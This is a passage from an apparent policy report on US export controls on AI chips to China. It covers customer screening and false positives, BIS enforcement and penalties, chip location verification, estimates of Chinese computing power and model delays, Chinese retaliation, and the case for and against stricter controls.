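A change of use can trigger the licence requirement, so a data centre operator has to keep a running total of use by all customers with the same ultimate parent, including at linked sites, and ask about ownership again whenever a customer gets a new owner.

#### Report

Exporters must keep records for five years, and those who use the exclusion for American-owned buyers must report the sales. Most other reporting is voluntary. A company that finds its own violation can disclose it to BIS and expect a smaller penalty. Unlike companies under the data rule, chip sellers have no general duty to report customers they refuse, so a front company that one distributor turns away can try another without BIS hearing about it.

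### How many honest customers a check flags

Even an accurate check will flag mostly honest customers if fronts are rare. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers, of whom 50 are fronts for listed companies. Its check flags 90% of the fronts and 5% of the honest customers. It finds

50 × 90% = 45 fronts

and also flags

9,950 × 5% ≈ 498 honest customers,

or about 11 for each front. If the provider closed every flagged account, 92% of the customers it lost would be innocent.

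The next table changes the assumed error rates.

| Share of fronts flagged | Share of honest customers flagged | Fronts found | Honest customers flagged | Honest customers per front found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 45 | 995 | 22 |
| 90% | 5% | 45 | 498 | 11 |
| 98% | 5% | 49 | 498 | 10 |
| 90% | 1% | 45 | 100 | 2 |
| 60% | 1% | 30 | 100 | 3 |

Reducing false alarms improves the ratio a great deal, but catching more of the fronts hardly changes it. A provider should therefore ask flagged customers for documents and close an account only if the answers are unsatisfactory. At four hours for each of the 543 flagged customers in the main example, the reviews would take one employee a little over a year.

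Checking only large customers means fewer checks and fewer honest customers flagged. Suppose 300 customers rent enough chips to matter, and 30 of them are fronts. The original check would find 27 fronts and flag about 14 honest customers, or one for every two fronts found. Limiting checks this way would miss the 20 smaller fronts. That is acceptable for controlling training runs but less so for distillation, where thousands of small accounts can work together.

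### What BIS can enforce

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls BIS's resources "extremely constrained". Congress gave the agency about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from about $191 million the year before. That budget has to cover controls on products ranging from machine tools to aircraft parts. It equals about a twentieth of the value of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed's affiliates imported.

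BIS made about 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, in which officials visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it exists and has the goods. The Center for a New American Security reported in June 2025 that a single export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australia. An officer who inspected one site every working day would complete about 250 checks a year, across all products, and have no time for other work. BIS also needs the host government's cooperation. If a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS can start a process that puts the buyer on the Entity List after another 60 days.

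The penalties can be large, though none of the three cases described here was about AI chips. In April 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei, at the time the biggest penalty BIS had imposed on its own. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, agreed in July 2025 to pay more than $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. In February 2026 Applied Materials settled for about $252 million over chipmaking equipment that went to the Chinese manufacturer SMIC through South Korea. That was twice the value of the shipments, the legal maximum.

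The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Seagate's penalty at more than twice its profit on the sales. If a company cares only about money, a fine of exactly twice the profit deters it only when it expects to be caught more than half the time. With one officer for South-East Asia, few sellers would expect that. The deterrent is stronger for listed companies, which also have reputations to protect and executives who fear prison. It is weaker for a front company with no assets, which can close before the fine arrives. BIS threatens foreign companies that help evade the November rule with Entity List designations and temporary bans on receiving American exports. These threats work only if the company still needs to buy goods that the restrictions would block.

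### Checking where a chip is

Chip location verification would partly make up for the shortage of inspectors. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip answered. S&P Global's *An Illinois Lawmaker's Plan to Block Global Chip Smuggling* (2025) calls this exchange a cryptographic challenge.

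The server also times the reply, as TechSpot explains. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and it has to go both ways. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is therefore at most

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres away.

A chip that replies to a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a signal can't make the round trip that quickly. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, and so can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Tim Fist, a former engineer, told reporters that the method could identify which country a chip is in, which is about as precise as an export rule needs. The method works only when the chip is online, so BIS would have to treat a long silence as a reason to inspect.

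#### Whether it is feasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the act, told MIT Technology Review that he recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting privately with "yeah, of course we can do this," according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment.

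Foster wants the bill to pass, but other evidence supports him. Reuters reported in 2025 that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, citing two people who knew its operations. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the act, notes that working prototypes exist on H100s. It also objects to trade associations' demand that the technology be validated "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, because nobody is likely to deploy it on that scale without one. Nvidia announced a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025, and confirmed that it could indicate which country chips were in. The industry's strongest remaining argument is about cost and reliability across millions of chips.

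#### What the act would require

The version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The department would choose among location signals, on-site inspections and other methods, so the act would not necessarily bring in the timing check. Newsroom America includes company attestations among the options. These would be the weakest, since a smuggler would sign a false one. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that companies would have to tell Commerce when a chip turns up away from its licensed location.

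Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because operators could prepare for the "periodic" inspections the bill calls for. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up dummy servers for auditors.

In November, lawmakers were considering adding the act and two other chip-security bills to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, backed a set of measures to restrict chip sales to China, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 under which an advanced chip would need a licence to operate, and that licence would be verified before the chip could connect.

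#### Where is not who

A location check shows where a chip is, but not who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would respond to the server in the same way in either case. Location verification would therefore help against the smuggling alleged in the Florida and Texas cases, where the chips themselves went to China or were meant to. It would not detect a Shanghai laboratory that rents chips in Johor. BIS can find such a customer only through the data centre's customer checks.

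### The countries in between

Singapore says it does not enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries" but does act against fraud and dishonesty, AsiaOne reports. A company there can break an American chip rule without breaking Singapore law, as long as it does not deceive anyone. The four people Singapore is prosecuting over chips face fraud charges.

If an exporter has a Singapore buyer state in writing who will use the servers and the buyer lies, Singapore's police have a possible crime to investigate. This makes the seller's questions more valuable, because the police may have nothing to investigate if the exporter never asked. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore was working with the United States to stop companies from "exploiting" the city for illegal chip transfers.

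Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips, or moves them through the country, to get a permit and notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. This requirement gives Malaysian customs a legal reason to stop a shipment to China even if no American rule mentions the sender. It covers only chips that leave Malaysia, so a data centre that keeps its chips there and rents them to a Chinese company doesn't need a permit.

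On 23 November 2026, the day BIS listed Megaspeed and its affiliates, Malaysia advised data centres to cut links with those firms, according to The New Indian Express. The advice applies to business inside the country, which the permit does not cover, but like the Entity List, it covers only firms that BIS has named. Malaysia was also investigating Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's subsidiary there, for possible diversion. Malaysian investigators can enter a data centre in the country and check the serial numbers, which BIS can't do without Malaysia's consent.

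## Judging whether the list works and what it costs

A list's effects on users in the listed countries are a better measure of whether it works than the number of charges, fines and new Entity List entries, because an agency can take many such actions while restricted chips keep arriving. The relevant effects are how much computing power those users get, what they pay for it, how much their models are delayed, and how much misuse the control prevents. Researchers can roughly estimate the amount of computing power but can hardly measure the misuse prevented.

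### Computing power

Researchers usually count computing power in H100-equivalents, so a chip with half the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as half an H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written soon after the Super Micro charges of March 2026, adds up the chips that Chinese companies get through each route and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk article worked from the computing those chips have to do and reached almost the same total, though its author admits to a lot of "vibes-based guessing".

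The Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) includes the Institute for Progress's own estimate, published in October.

| How Chinese companies get computing power | ChinaTalk, early 2026 | Institute for Progress, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips abroad | 1,026,000 (36%) | 24% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (16%) | 22% |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 (16%) | 54%, together with Chinese-made chips |
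| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 (32%) | Included in the row above |

Renting and smuggling supply about half of the total on both estimates. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, puts the share at almost half. The controls in force before November 2026 therefore missed much of the supply, and closing these two routes could make a real difference.

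China still has a small share of the world's computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates from customs records in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. ChinaTalk puts China's share at an eighth of the world total, but that includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Without those, China has about 1.8 million of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 9%.

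The November rule on remote access is too new to show up in any of these estimates, but the Institute for Progress has supplied a baseline for judging it. On earlier trends, China's total would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 8.8 million a year later, and the rented part would grow from 1.0 to 2.8 million. If the rule stopped all growth in rentals and nothing replaced them, the total at the end of 2027 would be

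8.8 − (2.8 − 1.0) = 7.0 million.

Even a completely successful rule would leave China with about half as much computing power again as it had in 2026.

Trade records are an easier way to check for smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the new licences for Malaysia work, that gap should narrow.

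### Price and delay

A control can also work by making computing power more expensive. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950DT, and about $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. The B300 does 4-bit arithmetic 6.75 times as fast, or about 3.4 times as much per dollar. The two chips move data to and from memory equally fast per dollar, so relying on Huawei's chip raises the cost of training a model more than the cost of much of the work of running one.

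The Institute for Progress estimated that if Washington allowed exports of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, a Chinese training cluster would cost only about 20% more than an equally powerful American one. Unlike the 3.4 figure, this estimate accounts for memory speed, so comparing the two overstates how much a ban on Blackwell chips adds to the price.

Most of the evidence on delay comes from unnamed insiders. *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Reuters report, reports that Zhipu missed its planned November release of its flagship GLM-5.5. The new limits on computing power could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, but people familiar with the company do not expect the next, Kimi K4, until mid-2027. Neither company answered Reuters' questions.

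The remote access rule explains little of why Zhipu missed its date, because it took effect only on 19 November. One insider blamed "increasingly effective" measures against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic took those measures themselves, so at least part of the delay came from private enforcement.

The rule is a likelier cause of delay at Moonshot, which trains its models on rented chips and prefers foreign suppliers. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Kimi K3. If K4 arrives in July 2027 instead of January, the rule will have delayed one leading developer by about six months. To get around the shortage, Moonshot has already rented more computing power in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. According to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026),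 the company has also begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out.

Running a popular model takes chips too. Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot once paused new subscriptions because its servers were near capacity. This is firmer evidence than a leak, although a sudden rise in demand can overload any company's servers.

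Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects Chinese models to trail their competitors by up to nine months. Their average lag since 2023 has been about seven months, so if nine months is the total lag, the controls and the measures against distillation would together add at most about two months.

Prevented misuse is the hardest effect to measure, because nobody can count attacks that did not happen. Anthropic's reports show that hackers it links to Russia got access to Claude anyway. A government could at least track how many of the attacks it investigates used a restricted American model and how many used one that anybody can download.

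### What the controls caused

China's effort to make its own chips began eight years before the first American controls on AI chips. Contrary Research's *Drawing Geopolitical Boundaries* dates it to a 2014 national plan and a state investment fund that started with $26.1 billion. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), from Hugging Face, which runs the largest open-model repository, finds that Chinese chip production sped up alongside the controls. This is a correlation, and some of that growth would be expected from the 2014 plan alone.

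Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of what Nvidia will ship. The main limit on Huawei's output is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

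The memory shortage exists largely because the United States and its allies also restrict sales of advanced memory and chipmaking machines to China. A ban on Nvidia's best chips sends customers to Huawei, but Huawei can't serve them all without more memory, so the ban probably added little to its output in 2026. It may add more later, because guaranteed customers make new factories a safer investment.

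Nvidia's market share in China is a poor guide to the effect of the controls, because estimates of it differ and Beijing caused some of the decline in sales. IDC, a market research firm, counted 678,000 Nvidia AI chips shipped to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). That gave Nvidia 34% of the market and Huawei 28%. Forkast puts Nvidia's remaining share at 8%. In May 2026 Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, but the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China since the United States first allowed the sales.

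Chinese developers' skill at getting good results from few chips also has several causes. Chan, testifying to a House committee in April 2026, attributes their focus on efficiency to limited computing power, limited capital and Beijing's priorities. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, likewise mentions tight financing alongside the export restrictions. Even without the controls, Chinese companies would have had less money than their American rivals and a reason to economise.

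### What the controls cost

The sales at stake are much larger than the sales known to be lost. The three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment had nearly $19 billion in sales in China in fiscal 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. A complete ban on such equipment would put all of that at risk. IDC's figures imply that Nvidia sold about 530,000 fewer chips in China in half a year, but part of that drop came from buyers obeying Beijing.

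Competitors in other countries pick up some of the business. A 2024 CSIS report, republished by The Republic of Agora (2024), found that foreign toolmakers had used American controls to win Chinese customers. China accounted for 29.1% of revenue at the Dutch company ASML in 2025, and for more than 40% at Tokyo Electron in fiscal 2025. These shares reflect the companies' dependence on China but don't measure how much business the controls brought them. Chinese chipmakers benefit too. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China's AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports a Morgan Stanley forecast that they will sell about $21 billion of AI chips at home in 2026 and supply 86% of a $67 billion market in 2030.

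The November rule has quickly affected South-East Asia. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and Moonshot reportedly cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell capacity in Indonesia. DAMAC, an Emirati company that has supplied computing power to Alibaba, dropped a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) add in *No Red Flags* that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

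Compliance costs are spread over thousands of companies, and nobody publishes a total. The cloud provider in the earlier example had to review 543 flagged customers at four hours each, which comes to about $217,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Suspending a rule doesn't remove the expense, since law firms such as Thompson Hine (2025) told exporters to expect the Affiliates Rule back. The government pays too. BIS is increasing its export control officers abroad from 8 in 2025 to 20 by the end of 2026, and wants 65 by the end of 2027 if Congress provides the money.

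Damage to research is harder to estimate in dollars. The order of June 2026 cut Anthropic's foreign engineers off from the company's newest models for two weeks. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that two bills, the Remote Access Security Act and one that would let BIS control exports of AI systems, would probably also slow AI development in the United States.

### Retaliation and bargaining

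China has lists of its own. On 4 April 2025 it put 11 American companies on its "unreliable entity list", which bars them from trading with China or making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026). The same month it put 16 American entities on its export control list, which bars Chinese exporters from sending them goods with both civilian and military uses. Chinese companies can apply for exceptions to both lists.

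Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, weapons and chipmaking machines, give China more power than either list, because it refines most of the world's supply. On 9 October 2025, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, Beijing announced that foreign-made products would need a Chinese licence if certain Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. It also extended its licence refusals to companies at least half owned by listed parties, the same threshold as in the American rule.

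Both sides eased their restrictions within weeks. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025. China suspended its October rare-earth measures for the same period and kept its April measures against the American companies suspended. A year later, BIS extended its suspension to 10 January 2027, and China extended the suspension of its two company lists by two months from 10 November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports the extension for one of those lists. Neither Chinese notice mentioned rare earths.

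#### Whether a list that governments trade loses force

If a government suspends a control in return for trade concessions, companies may decide to wait out the next one, and allies may doubt that the security threat was real. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* lists credibility among the things at stake in export controls, and finds that H200 sales to China make the policy ambiguous. Bargaining over a list also rewards retaliation, as when the United States suspended its Affiliates Rule a month after Beijing announced its rare-earth rules.

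The reply is that a control nobody can lift gives the other side no reason to change its behaviour. The Affiliates Rule helped Washington win relief from measures that threatened American factories, and the short extension keeps up the pressure. Companies also do not seem to have started ignoring BIS because of the suspension. When the remote access rule came out a year later, Nvidia and DAMAC reacted within days.

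The strength of that reply depends on whether a government can undo what it allows during a truce. It is therefore reasonable to bargain with rented computing power and API access, but not with delivered chips or model weights. The Affiliates Rule is a mixed case, because its suspension also lets listed companies' subsidiaries buy equipment they will keep.

In 2023 Rhodium Group's *All In* described the American controls as a bet that partners would eventually go along with them and that diplomacy could contain Chinese retaliation. Diplomacy did contain the retaliation in 2025, but the United States had to give up one of the controls.

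### Limits that do not depend on nationality

Suppose a start-up in Singapore wants to buy 1,000 H200s. Its founder, a Chinese citizen living in Singapore, owns 60% of the shares. The table applies two kinds of country list and four alternatives to the purchase.

| Approach | What decides | Result for the start-up | How a front company could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country list with a headquarters test | Where the top company has its head office | Not covered | Open a head office in Singapore |
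| Country list with a citizenship test for owners | The founder's passport and 60% stake | Covered | Put the shares in someone else's name |
| End use | What the chips will do | Allowed for, say, a translation model, but not for a weapons project | Describe the work falsely |
| Model capability | What the finished model can do, or how much computation went into it | Gets the chips, with duties only if the model crosses a limit | Hide or split the training run |
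| Verified customer | Ownership papers, site, payments and later inspections | Gets the chips after the check | Present genuine papers and hide the real user |
| Agreement with allies | The same rule in every supplier country | The same answer from every seller | Buy in a country outside the agreement |

Under the November rule, the start-up needs a licence to buy the chips for Singapore but not to rent them in Tokyo.

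A limit on end use targets the danger directly, but it depends on what the customer tells the seller. The November rule's exemption for recommender systems already has this weakness.

A capability limit would not affect this start-up for some time. At a third of their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, 1,000 H200s need about 175 days to perform 10²⁵ operations and 4.8 years to perform 10²⁶. The limit would apply equally to founders from Shanghai and Seoul. But by the time a government learns that a model is dangerous, the developer already has the chips and the weights, so a capability limit suits developers whom the government can inspect and punish.

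Verification means checking things the start-up can prove. Its chips and servers would draw about 1.3 megawatts, so it should be able to show a contract for that much power, along with its bank records and the names of its customers. ChinaTalk wants cloud companies to make such checks partly because nobody can measure Chinese access without them. Verification could also replace a ban on Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, includes a scenario in which Chinese customers rent chips through the large American cloud companies, which could monitor how the chips are used. The drawback is that the American lead shrinks, from seven times China's computing power in 2027 to between three and five times in 2030.

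Agreements with allies would stop the start-up from getting a different answer in Tokyo than in Singapore. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* describes how the United States has offered exemptions to countries such as Japan and the Netherlands if they adopt matching controls. But the members of an agreement still need a rule to apply.

The honest start-up does best under verification and worst under the citizenship test, which it has no way to pass. A country list still helps a verifier decide which customers to check most thoroughly.

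### The case for and the case against

Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that progress in AI increasingly depends on vast amounts of computing power, which China cannot make itself. He cites estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that Huawei will produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, also concludes that Huawei can't catch up and the controls should stay. If they are right, a list aimed at China denies Chinese companies computing power they can't get elsewhere, without BIS having to investigate each buyer.

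Rhodium Group also reports that Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think AI may soon do much of the work of building better AI, which could turn a lead of months into a lasting one. They also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own most dangerous work only if China slows down too.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's path to self-reliance and waste a chance to keep it dependent on American chips, according to Rhodium Group's summary. He has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but Hugging Face, which sells none, supports part of his argument. It notes that Chinese companies have begun running strong open models on Huawei and Cambricon chips, and thinks scarcity probably prompted many of the innovations they have since published. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power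 as China since 2022, yet Chinese models have trailed by only about seven months, partly because of distillation.

Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 allow a rough test of Huang's argument.

| How far American computing power exceeds China's in 2030 | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through American cloud companies | 5 times | 3 times |
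| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

If Huang is right that controls alone would move China from slow growth to quick growth, the United States would end up with five times China's computing power with or without strict enforcement. Strict enforcement would have given it a much larger lead in the meantime, at 12 times in 2027. But the United States would also have given up the revenue, and China would depend less on American chips by 2030. If China's production grows at the same pace under either policy, as the 2014 plan and the shortage of memory suggest it might, strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in both columns.
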